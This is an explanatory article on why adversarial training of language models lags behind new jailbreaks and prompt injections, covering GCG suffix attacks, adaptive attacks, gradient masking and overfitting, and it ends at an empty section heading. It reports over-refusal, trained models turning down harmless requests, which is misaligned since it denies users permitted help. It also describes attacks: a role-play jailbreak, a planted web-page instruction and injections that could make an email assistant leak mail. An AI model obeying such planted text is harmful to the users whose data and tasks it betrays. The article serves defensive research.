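# Why Adversarial Training of Language Models Lags Behind New Attacks

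## How adversarial training of a language model works

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to resist attacks by training it on them. The developer searches for inputs that make the model fail, adds them to the training data with the correct responses, and trains the model again. Researchers first used the method on image classifiers in the 2010s. Developers of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use it in safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and ignore instructions from unauthorized people.

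Adversarial training usually makes a model much better at resisting the family of attacks it was trained on, but then someone finds another family that works. So far, finding a new working attack has taken less effort than training a model to resist it. Researchers disagree about whether this difference, called the offence–defence gap, is permanent. Much of the disagreement depends on details of the training procedure, especially what the developer counts as an attack and how hard the developer looks for one.

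### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a developer might train a publisher's chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel. When a user asks for the ending outright, the chatbot declines. The user then asks for a short play in which two characters discuss the last chapter, and the chatbot writes a scene that reveals the murderer. Real jailbreaks use similar disguises (rewording, role-play, indirection) on more serious subjects. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an account of how OpenAI hardens its models, lists self-harm, illicit advice, and biological, chemical and cyber risks.

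A prompt injection is an instruction placed in text the model reads, intended to override the instructions it should follow. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page about gardening, where the page's owner has added a line telling AI systems to reply only with the word "banana". If the assistant replies "banana", the injection has worked. This example is harmless, but the same mechanism could make an assistant with access to someone's email forward private emails to a stranger.

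The gardening case is an indirect prompt injection, in which a third party attacks the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. In a direct prompt injection, the user's own message tries to override the instructions of the company that set up the chatbot, such as an instruction never to reveal a PIN. OpenAI trains its models to rank system and developer messages above the user's messages, and the user's messages above web pages and other tool outputs.

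### The objective, and where it came from

Adversarial training grew out of a surprising finding in computer vision. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a classifier labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would alter the label. The changes were too small to see, yet they could make the network give whatever label the researchers chose. In one set of quite different photographs, every image was labelled "ostrich". The researchers also mixed a pool of these adversarial examples into the training set, continually replacing part of the pool with fresh ones. A small network for reading handwritten digits reached a test error below 1.2% this way, compared with 1.6% using a standard technique alone. This was a gain in ordinary accuracy, which is little evidence of resistance to attack. The search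 for adversarial examples was also slow.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made adversarial training fast. Their attack calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then shifts every pixel by the same fixed amount in the harmful direction, all in one step. They gave clean and attacked images equal weight in training and regenerated the attacks as the model changed. On handwritten digits, the error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on images with random noise of the same size still got between 86% and 90% of the attacked images wrong, so almost all the benefit came from searching for damaging changes rather than just varying the data.

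Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the goal that these procedures were approximating:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[\,W_\theta(x,y)\,\bigr], \qquad\text{with}\qquad W_\theta(x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The pair $(x,y)$ is an input and its correct answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the distribution of such pairs. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output gets worse, and $W$ is the largest loss an attacker can cause on the input $x$. The attacker's change to the input is $\delta$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes. This set is part of the threat model, which specifies what attackers may change, what they may know and what resources they may use.

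The formula describes the model with the lowest average loss when every input has been changed in the most damaging way allowed. For each input, the inner search finds the allowed change that most raises the current model's loss. The outer update then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed inputs. Mądry and colleagues ran the inner search with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the result back into $\mathcal{S}$ whenever a step leaves it.

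If training makes this worst-case loss small, no attack in $\mathcal{S}$ will work. This guarantee covers only the attacks in $\mathcal{S}$, and it holds only if the inner search found the worst case, since a weak search can make a weak model look strong. Most of the trouble with language models comes from one of these two conditions. For images, Mądry and colleagues had decent evidence that their search found the worst case. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images, and the losses it reached clustered tightly, with no outliers. Even so, their best classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, labelled only 46% of the images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

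### What changes when the input is text

For images, researchers could at least agree on $\mathcal{S}$. A typical rule lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. This rule isn't meant to cover every attack that matters, but it sets a minimum requirement that anyone can measure. Limiting the change makes sense because the correct label depends on the original picture. A slightly altered picture of a cat should still be labeled a cat, but replacing it with a picture of a dog changes the correct label, so it doesn't count as an attack.

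Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that nothing comparable exists for jailbreaks. The developer wants the model never to produce harmful text, whatever the input, so an attack doesn't have to stay close to an original prompt, and researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. The loss is also hard to specify, because "harmful" has no formal definition. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly notes that the field has no standard definition of a valid jailbreak. For example, if a user pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but the user has learned nothing new. OpenAI's training procedure discards such attacks, which is sensible, but another developer could decide differently.

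One can still pick a narrower set and work with that. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write out the case in which the attacker may add a fixed number of tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of a prompt, so that $x+\delta$ now means the prompt followed by the attacker's suffix. The set is finite but enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a suffix of 20, there are about $10^{94}$ possibilities. Nor can the search move through them in tiny steps, since a token, unlike a pixel, cannot change by 1/255. (Xhonneux and colleagues get round this by training on continuous attacks, which perturb the model's internal numerical vectors and leave the text alone.)

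The best-known automated search over suffixes is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). It looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply to a forbidden request by agreeing. The algorithm uses the model's gradients to choose candidate token swaps, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The researchers optimised suffixes on small open models and found that they also worked on commercial models they could only query. The suffixes succeeded on up to 84% of test requests for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but 2.1% for Claude.

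Those percentages are out of date because they describe models from 2023, and attacks have improved since then too. In 2025, Rando and colleagues wrote that human attackers were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs. By July 2026, Wallace and colleagues had reported that GPT-Red, a language model that OpenAI trained to write attacks, found more working prompt injections than human testers did in the same set of scenarios. GCG remains important mainly because so many later studies train on it, test on it, or both.

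### One round of training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, give an unusually complete description of a training loop. Most of their models are language models converted into classifiers, for example to decide whether an email is spam, which makes success and failure easy to check. The attacker may add ten tokens to the email. The loop starts with a model that already does the task well and an empty pool, and each round goes like this:

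1. Attack the current model. Take a random subset of the clean training emails and run GCG on each one, to find a suffix that makes the model give the wrong label.
2. Add the results, 200 attacked emails per round, to the pool. Each keeps its correct label: a spam email with ten odd tokens on the end is still spam.
3. Build a training set of 1,000 emails from the pool and the clean data. In the first round that means 200 attacked and 800 clean. By the fourth round the proportions have reversed, and they stay there.
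4. Train the model on this mixture, save a copy, and go back to the first step with the new model as the target.

The first step is the formula's inner search, and the last is its outer update. Howe and colleagues add every attack to the pool, although descriptions of adversarial training often include only the successful ones. Once the pool is large enough, they sample more heavily from recent attacks and from those that cause a high loss. They also strengthen the attack during training, from 8 search steps in the early rounds to 64 at the end, because an attack of fixed strength soon stops succeeding and the model then has little to learn from. The clean emails are included to protect ordinary performance, and accuracy on emails without an attack usually held steady or improved.

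On several tasks, just five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, counted over the examples that the model had classified correctly before the attack. But the loop only approximates the formula, because part of the pool consists of attacks on earlier versions of the model, and 64 steps of search may well miss the worst suffix. A longer search takes more compute in every round.

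Commercial developers run the same basic loop on a much larger scale. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI generated the attacks with GPT-Red, which had learned to attack through self-play, training against defending models that were learning at the same time. The model encountered the attacks during ordinary tasks, such as checking a calendar or searching the web, in text that GPT-Red had altered.

### Example answers and rewards

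In step 4, the developer has to decide how to tell the model which responses are good. An email has one correct label for a spam filter to assign, but a chatbot can respond to an attack in many acceptable ways.

One option is to supply example answers. In the method that Xhonneux and colleagues use, each harmful prompt $x$ comes with a safe reply $y$ and a harmful reply $\hat{y}$, and training minimises the average of

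$$-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

where $f_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to reply $y$ after prompt $x$. The first term pulls the model towards the safe reply under attack, and the second pushes it away from the harmful one. The inner search differs a little from the image version: it looks for the $\delta$ that makes the particular reply $\hat{y}$ most likely, where the image attacker was content with any mistake. The third term covers ordinary questions $x_u$ with good answers $y_u$, and it is needed. The safe reply in these experiments was always the same one-line apology, and a model that gave it in response to everything would do perfectly well on the first two terms. Even with such a term, Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model from an earlier adversarial training method, R2D2,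 often turned down harmless requests. This is over-refusal, a common side effect of training for robustness.

The other option is to train the model with a reward. The developer gives the model the attacked prompt without an example answer, and the model writes a response. A program or a second language model scores the response, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the formula, the loss becomes the negative of the reward. OpenAI's reward for prompt injections gives credit only if the model ignores the planted instruction and also finishes the user's original task, so refusing to do anything earns no credit. For jailbreaks, a grader measures how close the response comes to the most harmful answer possible, and the model is trained to keep that score low.

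Example answers give the model precise guidance, but someone has to write them, and the model learns to imitate them as written. Training with a reward lets the model find its own way of handling an attack, but the result depends on the grader. If the grader fails to recognize a certain kind of bad response, training will reward the model for producing it.

### What the attacker knows, and what counts as a success

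The same trained model can look strong or weak depending on the threat model in the test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, as GCG requires. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may include the probabilities the model gave to each token or only the finished text. An ordinary user of a commercial chatbot usually sees only the text. However, an attacker without white-box access to a closed model can develop a suffix on an open model and then try it on the closed one, as Zou and colleagues did.

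GPT-Red's threat model lets the attacker alter only one tool response or a small set of files without special privileges. The attacker typically sees the user's latest message and the text it will replace, and it may query the target a limited number of times. Nasr and colleagues set no comparable limit on the attacker's computing power. They do not consider a defence meaningfully secure if a day's computation on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it.

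Papers usually report an attack success rate, but they count successes in different ways. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed the practice of the time and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Under that rule, a nonsensical reply counts as a successful attack, and a fully compliant answer counts as a failed one if it includes the word "illegal". Researchers now mostly have another language model judge the replies, which is better, but Rando and colleagues point out that such judges are less reliable than people and that attackers can fool them too.

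An attack's reported success rate depends as much on the denominator as on the judge that decides whether an attempt worked. Some papers report the share of attempts that work, and others report the share of test cases in which at least one attempt works. Wallace and colleagues use both measures in different parts of the same paper. The two figures can differ greatly. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of working, an attacker who tries 20 times will get through in about 64% of test cases.

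Tests also differ in where their attacks come from. A static test runs the model against a fixed list of attacks collected beforehand. It is easy to run and repeat, and two well-known benchmarks, DecodingTrust and TrustLLM, used only static tests for jailbreaks. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or optimises against the particular defence under test. The attacker doesn't need white-box access, only the chance to try something, see the result and adjust. Nasr and colleagues ran both kinds of test on Spotlighting, a defence that marks the trusted parts of a prompt and tells the model to attend to them. The static attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of test cases, and an adaptive search succeeded in more than 95%. Spotlighting involves no training, but three of the twelve defences they examined did train on attacks, and adaptive attacks got past those as well.

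## Why training against one attack leaves the next one open

No developer can compute the worst attack on every possible input, so training relies on the attacks a search finds. Those attacks may leave out whole kinds, or the search may miss the worst examples of the kinds it covers. Training on new attacks can also undo the effect of training on old ones, and resistance to one kind can reduce resistance to another. These faults need different repairs, but they look much the same from outside because each appears as a successful attack. Researchers found most of them in image classifiers, and the evidence from language models is patchier.

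### Attacks missing from the pool

Leaving aside the clean examples, the loss in one round of training is an average over the pool of attacks $P$:

$$\hat{R}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(x',\,y)\in P} L_\theta(x',y)$$

where $x'$ is an attacked input and $y$ its correct response. An attack outside $P$ adds nothing to the sum. Two models that behave identically on the pool therefore get the same loss, however differently they behave everywhere else.

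Suppose the publisher with the detective novel trains its chatbot on a thousand requests that disguise the question about the murderer as a request for a play. The chatbot could learn to check whether its answer would reveal the ending, or it could learn to refuse all requests for plays, which is probably easier because the word "play" appears in the request. Both get a perfect loss on the training data. If the chatbot learns to refuse plays, a user who asks for a letter from the detective to her sister will get the ending, which is a new jailbreak, and a user who wants a play about two gardeners will get a refusal, which is over-refusal. The publisher can rule out this shortcut by adding harmless requests for plays to the training data, but others remain, such as refusing any play that mentions a detective.

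Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that such gaps explain why hardened language models still fail in simple ways. A model may refuse a request with an elaborate optimised suffix, then answer the same request when it is phrased in the past tense or in a language with little training data. These are ordinary sentences that the training set happened to leave out. They split a model's error under attack into two parts. One arises because the training prompts poorly represent the range of possible prompts, and the other because the inner search fails to find the worst change to each prompt. Most earlier work on adversarial training for language models concentrated on the search.

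To separate the two, Hu and colleagues trained several versions of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. One version trained on continuous attacks against a fixed set of harmful requests. Another trained without continuous attacks but on a much more varied set of prompts from a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. A third version had both. The researchers then attacked each version on 100 harmful behaviours and measured the share for which an attack worked. The table gives the results for an attack that tries many random alterations of a prompt, an attack that uses prompts from the diffusion method, and an attacker who may use any of the five attacks in the test.

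| Extra training | Random alterations | Diffusion prompts | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous attacks | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Varied prompts | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Both | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Training on continuous attacks completely stopped the random alterations but barely affected the diffusion prompts. Training on varied prompts did roughly the opposite. A developer who tested either model only against the attack it resisted better would have greatly overestimated its security.

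The 32% in the last row doesn't measure resistance to an unseen attack. The harmful behaviours in training and testing came from different benchmarks, but the same method produced both the varied training prompts and the diffusion attack. Combined training also did not reduce over-refusal compared with continuous-attack training. On XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests that may sound dangerous, the original model scored 0.660, and both the continuous-attack model and the combined model scored 0.464.

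To test whether varied prompts helped only because there were more of them, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts per behaviour, then trained one model on the 16 most effective attacks for each behaviour and another on the 16 least effective. The first model resisted diffusion prompts on 78% of behaviours and the second on 39%. Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%, which suggests that the prompts' effectiveness mattered more than their number.

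The paper also proves that if the loss never exceeds $M$ in size, and the generator's prompts differ from real ones by an average distance $\varepsilon$, then measuring the average loss on generated prompts gives an error of at most $2M\varepsilon$. This bound is correct but not very reassuring, because nobody knows $\varepsilon$ for natural language, and the bound concerns an average over likely prompts, whereas an attacker can pick an unlikely one. The continuous attacks are supposed to handle unlikely inputs, but they only search near the prompts the generator wrote.

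Training against one attack also leaves gaps in text classifiers, where an attack's success is easier to judge. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers until suffix attacks worked on fewer than 5% of the examples the models had originally classified correctly. The models still resisted when the same attack ran for longer, but none reliably resisted the same kind of attack at the start of the text. Nasr and colleagues concluded from the defences they broke that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise, and that even optimising new attacks during training has given meaningful robustness only within the space of attacks searched.

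### Searches that miss the worst attack

Even when the developer has chosen the right kind of attack, the inner search may not find its strongest form. The clearest example comes from image models trained with the fast one-step method that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. These models did well against the one-step attack, but researchers later broke them with attacks that took several smaller steps.

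In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) worked out much of why training against one attack leaves a model open to the next. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks that could change each pixel by at most 8/255, then tested them with projected gradient descent, using 50 steps from each of ten random starting points. The model trained with the plain one-step method had 85% accuracy on ordinary images and 0% on attacked ones. For a while during training, it resisted this stronger attack reasonably well. Then, within a couple of passes through the data, its accuracy under that attack fell to zero, even on the images it was training on.

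Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) describes how accuracy against the one-step attack rises sharply at the same moment, so a developer who tested only against that attack would think training was going better than ever.

The plain one-step attack changes each pixel by the full permitted amount or not at all. A model trained against it can therefore learn to resist only those changes and remain weak against intermediate ones. When Wong and colleagues attacked a collapsed model with the multi-step search, the search did tend to find intermediate changes. Their remedy was to start the single step from a random point within the permitted range, which raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 44%. A slightly longer step raised it to 46%. Accuracy returned to 0% when the step was so long that it pushed every pixel back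 to the edge of the range. Training with a seven-step search reached 51%, but took 69 minutes instead of 12.

Weak searches may not explain every failure of adversarial training. Wong and colleagues concluded that training attacks must span the whole threat model, but once they do, the search can apparently be quite crude. They checked this exactly on small networks that read handwritten digits, using a method that proves whether any permitted change would alter the answer. When each pixel could change only slightly, one-step training with random starts produced a network that was provably safe on 96.8% of images, compared with 96.7% for multi-step training.

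One-step training with random starts can still collapse, according to *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) notes that some proposed remedies take as long as the multi-step training they were meant to replace. Image researchers were still testing for the problem in June 2026, when *SORA* included plain one-step training as a baseline to see whether other methods avoided the collapse.

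A thorough search takes much more computation for text than for images. According to Nasr and colleagues, the standard setting for GCG, the suffix search, is 500 steps with 512 queries to the model at each step, or 256,000 evaluations for one 20-token suffix. The severe image test above takes 500 gradient steps in total, including its ten restarts. If Howe and colleagues had run GCG at its standard setting instead of stopping at 64 steps, a single round of 200 attacks would have needed about 51 million evaluations, and every new version of the model needs a new search.

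Continuous attacks avoid most of this computation, but the developer is then solving a slightly different problem. The search covers many internal vectors that correspond to no text, and it starts from a particular list of prompts. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that continuous training works well against suffixes, since GCG worked on only 4% of behaviours afterwards, but poorly against a newly worded request. Wong and colleagues' experiments on catastrophic overfitting all use images, and the explanation about intermediate pixel values doesn't apply to words, which have no intermediate values. It might apply to continuous attacks, which search through a range of numerical values.

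### Gradient masking

A search can also fail because training, or some other part of the defence, has spoiled the information that guides it. If the loss is flat around the input, or the gradient points the wrong way, a gradient-based attack fails even though a damaging input may lie close by. This is called gradient masking, and it makes the model score well in tests that rely on such attacks.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined how common masked gradients were in nine image defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their defence held up against attackers with full access to the model, but none offered a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Some had steps with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and others ran such long chains of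 computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers adapted their attacks to each obstacle while keeping to the original papers' threat models. They broke one of the seven defences partly and the other six completely, reducing the accuracy of those six under attack to between 0% and 9%.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not depend on masking. It kept 47% accuracy under attack, close to the figure originally claimed. The result deservedly did a lot for the method's reputation, but the attacker in that test kept to the same limit on pixel changes that the model had trained on.

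The paper also lists five warning signs of gradient masking: one-step attacks do better than many-step ones; attackers who can only query the model do better than those who can see inside it; random guessing finds attacks where gradients find none; allowing bigger changes to the input doesn't help the attacker; and attacks allowed unlimited changes still succeed less than 100% of the time. Many researchers later treated this list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against that in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because a defence can show none of the five signs and still owe its robustness to masking.

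The designers of most of those seven defences had built the obstacle in, usually without meaning to mislead anyone. Adversarial training can also produce one by itself. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes catastrophic overfitting as a case of this, in which the model can most easily reduce its loss against a one-step attack by making the attack's single gradient useless.

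Training against a stronger attack can still leave a network open to a different one. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) examined a handwritten-digit classifier trained against many-step attacks. Most pixels in these images are completely black, and the network's first layer had learned to ignore any pixel below a certain brightness. This made the network genuinely resistant to an attacker who could brighten every pixel slightly, but an attacker who could brighten a few pixels a lot could exceed the threshold. Because the loss was flat below the threshold, a gradient-based search couldn't detect that a large change would work. Attacks that didn't use gradients broke the network easily.

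When Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on several kinds of pixel attack together, it learned the same trick, and its real accuracy against them was about 50%. The network with the threshold had a lower loss on gradient-based few-pixel attacks than networks that had trained on those attacks and become resistant to them. Since training was guided only by this loss, it favored the fake solution over real resistance.

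Masking is harder to diagnose in a language model. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on text unreliable in general and recommend attacks that work directly with words, so we can conclude little from a failed GCG run. In Hu and colleagues' tests of the original Llama model, before any of their training, GCG worked on 39% of behaviours and random alterations worked on 99%. Athalye and colleagues list it as a warning sign of masking when an attack that needs no access to the model's internals does better than one that does. But nobody had trained this model on GCG, so the more likely explanation is that GCG isn't a very good search method. This also makes it hard to interpret the results for Circuit Breakers, a defence that redirects the internal representations behind harmful answers. GCG succeeded on 3% of behaviours and random alterations on 56%. The difference could reflect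 masking or a gap in coverage, and we can't tell which from these two figures.

### The attacker moves last

Even with perfect searches, a developer can train indefinitely without making progress. In a simple example, only two attacks exist, A and B, and the developer can produce two models. The figures below are invented and give the share of test cases in which each attack works.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
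|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 80% |
| Model 2 | 80% | 5% |

If the attacker had to commit to an attack first, the developer could choose the matching model and hold the success rate to 5%. In reality the developer releases a model and the attacker then studies it. Against model 1 the attacker uses B, against model 2 the attacker uses A, and either way the attack works in 80% of cases. With $s(m,a)$ for the success rate of attack $a$ on model $m$,

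$$\max_a \min_m s(m,a) = 5\% \qquad\text{but}\qquad \min_m \max_a s(m,a) = 80\%.$$

The difference is entirely due to the order in which the attacker and defender move. Athalye and colleagues describe the same asymmetry, in which an attacker needs only one way through but a defender has to show that there isn't any.

Suppose the developer always retrains on the latest attack. While model 1 is in use, people discover B. The developer trains on B and gets model 2, which lowers B's success rate from 80% to 5%. Attackers then go back to A, so the developer trains on A and gets model 1 again. This cycle can continue indefinitely. The developer can truthfully report a 75-point improvement each time, but an attacker who moves last still has an 80% success rate.

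Keeping both models and choosing between them at random for each request gives limited protection against repeated attempts. A single attempt with either attack has a 42.5% chance of working, but if attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five times succeeds with probability $1-0.575^5$, or about 94%.

Training on A and B together could do much better. In the best case, it gives a third model that fails on 5% of test cases under each attack. An attacker who can choose the attack for each case would then succeed in between 5% and 10% of cases, depending on how much the cases where each attack works overlap. This is why it helps to keep old attacks in the pool, as Howe and colleagues do, although they favor recent attacks, which protects less against forgetting than equal sampling would.

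The cycle assumes that training on B undoes what the model learned from A. Neural networks often do get worse at an old task when they train only on a new one, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Hu and colleagues' table isn't evidence of this effect, although it resembles the invented game, with 0% and 88% in one row and 88% and 23% in the next. Both of those models started from the same original, which already failed on 99% and 98% of behaviours, so the model trained on varied prompts never had any resistance to random alterations to lose. To show forgetting, researchers would have to train the model that scores 0% on random alterations further, on varied prompts alone, and see whether the 0% rises. The table does support the last step of the argument, because training on both kinds of data cut the success rate for an attacker with a choice of five attacks from 88% to 36%.

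A faster kind of cycling can occur inside a single training run if the attacker and defender learn at the same time. Take a game in which the score is $xy$, where the defender adjusts $x$ to lower the score and the attacker adjusts $y$ to raise it. Neither side can gain by moving away from $x=y=0$. But if both follow their gradients at once, with steps of size $\eta$, then

$$x' = x-\eta y,\qquad y' = y+\eta x,\qquad x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

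Each step takes them a little further from the balance point, so they spiral outwards even though both players' gradients are correct. Ordinary adversarial training avoids this simplest version of the problem because it searches for new attacks on each new model, instead of updating an attacker in small steps alongside the model. Large models are also much more complicated than $xy$, so the example shows only that two learners who each improve against the other may not converge.

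### When resistance to one attack costs resistance to another

The third model in the game, with 5% under both attacks, may not exist. Tramèr and Boneh tested this on CIFAR-10 images. One attacker could change every pixel slightly, by up to 4/255, and another could change a few pixels a lot, within a limit on the total change. A model trained only against the slight changes classified 71.0% of images correctly under that attack, and one trained only against the few-pixel attack classified 66.2% correctly under that one. In the final test, the attacker could use whichever attack worked on each image. A single model that matched both of these results could have reached 66.2% in this test if the two attacks had succeeded on the same images.

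The model trained only on slight changes fell to 16.4%. The best model trained on both attacks, which learned from whichever was more damaging for each image, reached 61.1%. Competition between the attacks therefore lowered the result by about five percentage points from the ideal, a small loss compared with the 45 points gained by training on both. In most of the other combinations tested, the loss was also between five and ten points. Training on more attacks also takes more computing power, since the developer has to run a separate search for each kind.

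Tramèr and Boneh use a toy example to show how resisting one attack can leave a classifier open to another. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the correct label (+1 or −1), and many weak features, which are each only slightly correlated with the label but are informative together. One attack makes a single large change, flipping the strong feature. The other changes every feature slightly, so that the weak features lean towards the wrong label. A classifier can resist the first attack by relying on the weak features, or the second by relying on the strong one, but they prove that no classifier can do both. For these inputs, the average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They note that real data are much more complicated and that the theorem doesn't show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

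They also found that training on two attacks does not fully protect a model against mixtures of them, which is arguably worse news for developers. A model trained on slight pixel changes and small rotations of the image kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one or the other, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both. On handwritten digits, the same kind of mixture reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. Text allows an enormous number of mixtures, since one prompt can combine a rewording, a change of language and a role-play.

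It is unclear whether language models face a similar trade-off. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, diffusion prompts succeeded on 23% of behaviours against the model trained on varied prompts alone, and on 32% against the model also trained on continuous attacks. We would expect this if training against one attack weakened the defence against another, but chance could easily produce a difference of nine behaviours out of a hundred, and continuous attacks also change the training in other ways.

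### Training for too long

Image classifiers have another failing that is easy to confuse with catastrophic overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training with the full many-step search and recorded the error on attacked test images throughout training. The error reached a low of 43.2% shortly after they first reduced the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each update, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. The loss on attacked *training* images kept falling throughout. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

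This is called robust overfitting. The model learned to resist attacks on the images it had seen, but less and less of that resistance carried over to new images. Neither a weak search nor an unfamiliar kind of attack can be responsible, because the search was strong and the attack was the same in training and testing. Large networks rarely overfit like this in standard training, and developers usually train them for as long as their budgets allow.

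The best single remedy was to stop training early. Rice and colleagues showed that Mądry and colleagues' original method, stopped at the right time, performed as well as nearly all the more sophisticated methods published since. This suggests that a fair amount of the apparent progress came from when researchers stopped training. Other standard remedies, such as penalising large parameters or altering the training images, did no better than stopping early. Extra unlabelled images were a partial exception, sometimes producing a more robust model, but the results varied widely from one pass through the data to the next.

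Those experiments also used images. In the closest comparison for language models, Howe and colleagues found that classifiers kept getting more robust on held-out examples with more rounds of adversarial training. Robust overfitting would have made them less robust on those examples, but the procedure generates new attacked examples in every round, so the model has less opportunity to memorise a fixed set.

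### Landscape or coverage

All of this might have a single cause: adversarial training is a hard optimisation problem, and training may get stuck at parameters where the loss is far above its minimum. If so, tests should show that the model is still weak against the attacks it trained on, because it never properly learned to handle them. If the cause is instead a coverage failure, the model should resist those attacks but remain weak against others.

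For images, gradient descent mostly seems to succeed in lowering the training loss. Tramèr and Boneh's models trained on two kinds of attack reached 100% accuracy on their attacked training images, and in Rice and colleagues' experiments the training loss kept falling long after the test results had begun to deteriorate. Neither result is what one would expect if training were stuck in a local minimum. The attacker runs a different search, changing the input to raise the loss. Gradient masking flattens the loss around the input, so the developer's own search for attacks finds weak ones.

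A model with catastrophic overfitting is strong against the exact attack it trained on, so its collapse can be mistaken for a coverage problem. Finding the cause requires changing one thing at a time. Running a harder search on the training inputs, under the same limits, will reveal a weak inner search or masking. Running the training attack on new inputs will reveal robust overfitting. If the model passes both checks and still falls to a different kind of attack, the cause is coverage. The mechanisms then sort as follows.

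| Mechanism | Would a better search remove it? | Would broader data remove it? | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missing from the pool | No, if it searches the same set | Yes, for the kinds added | Images and language models |
| Catastrophic overfitting | Yes | No | Images |
| Gradient masking | Yes, if the search can do without gradients | No | Images; hard to diagnose in text |
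| Cycling and forgetting | No | Yes, if old attacks stay in the pool | Argument and general experience of neural networks |
| Competition between attacks | No | Only in part | Images; one ambiguous result in text |
| Robust overfitting | No | Perhaps; stopping early is more dependable | Images |

Competition between attacks should worry developers most. If two attacks require a model to rely on conflicting features, neither a better search nor a larger pool will produce a model that resists both. In the image results, however, this conflict accounts for only five or ten points, while the most widely reported failures are around 80 points.

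Among studies of language models, Howe and colleagues' work on classifiers comes closest to a full set of checks. The attack used in training rarely worked on held-out examples, even when they ran it at greater strength, but it worked more often when they moved it to another position. This is clearly a coverage failure, though the task was narrow and the attack was ten tokens long.

The evidence from chatbots is less clear. Diffusion prompts still worked against Hu and colleagues' combined model on 32% of behaviours, even though it had been trained on prompts of exactly that type. On the simple version of the test, this supports the landscape explanation. But the 32% was measured on new behaviours, so it could equally reflect too little training data. A separate comparison by Hu and colleagues gives some support to the second explanation. As the number of training prompts per behaviour rose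 from 1 to 16, the share of behaviours on which the attack worked fell from 54% to 22%, and more prompts wouldn't obviously help with a landscape problem. Running the attack on the training behaviours would help to distinguish the two explanations. A high success rate would mean that the model had failed to learn what it was trained on, and a low one would mean that it needed more training data.

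## The case that the attacker's advantage cannot be trained away

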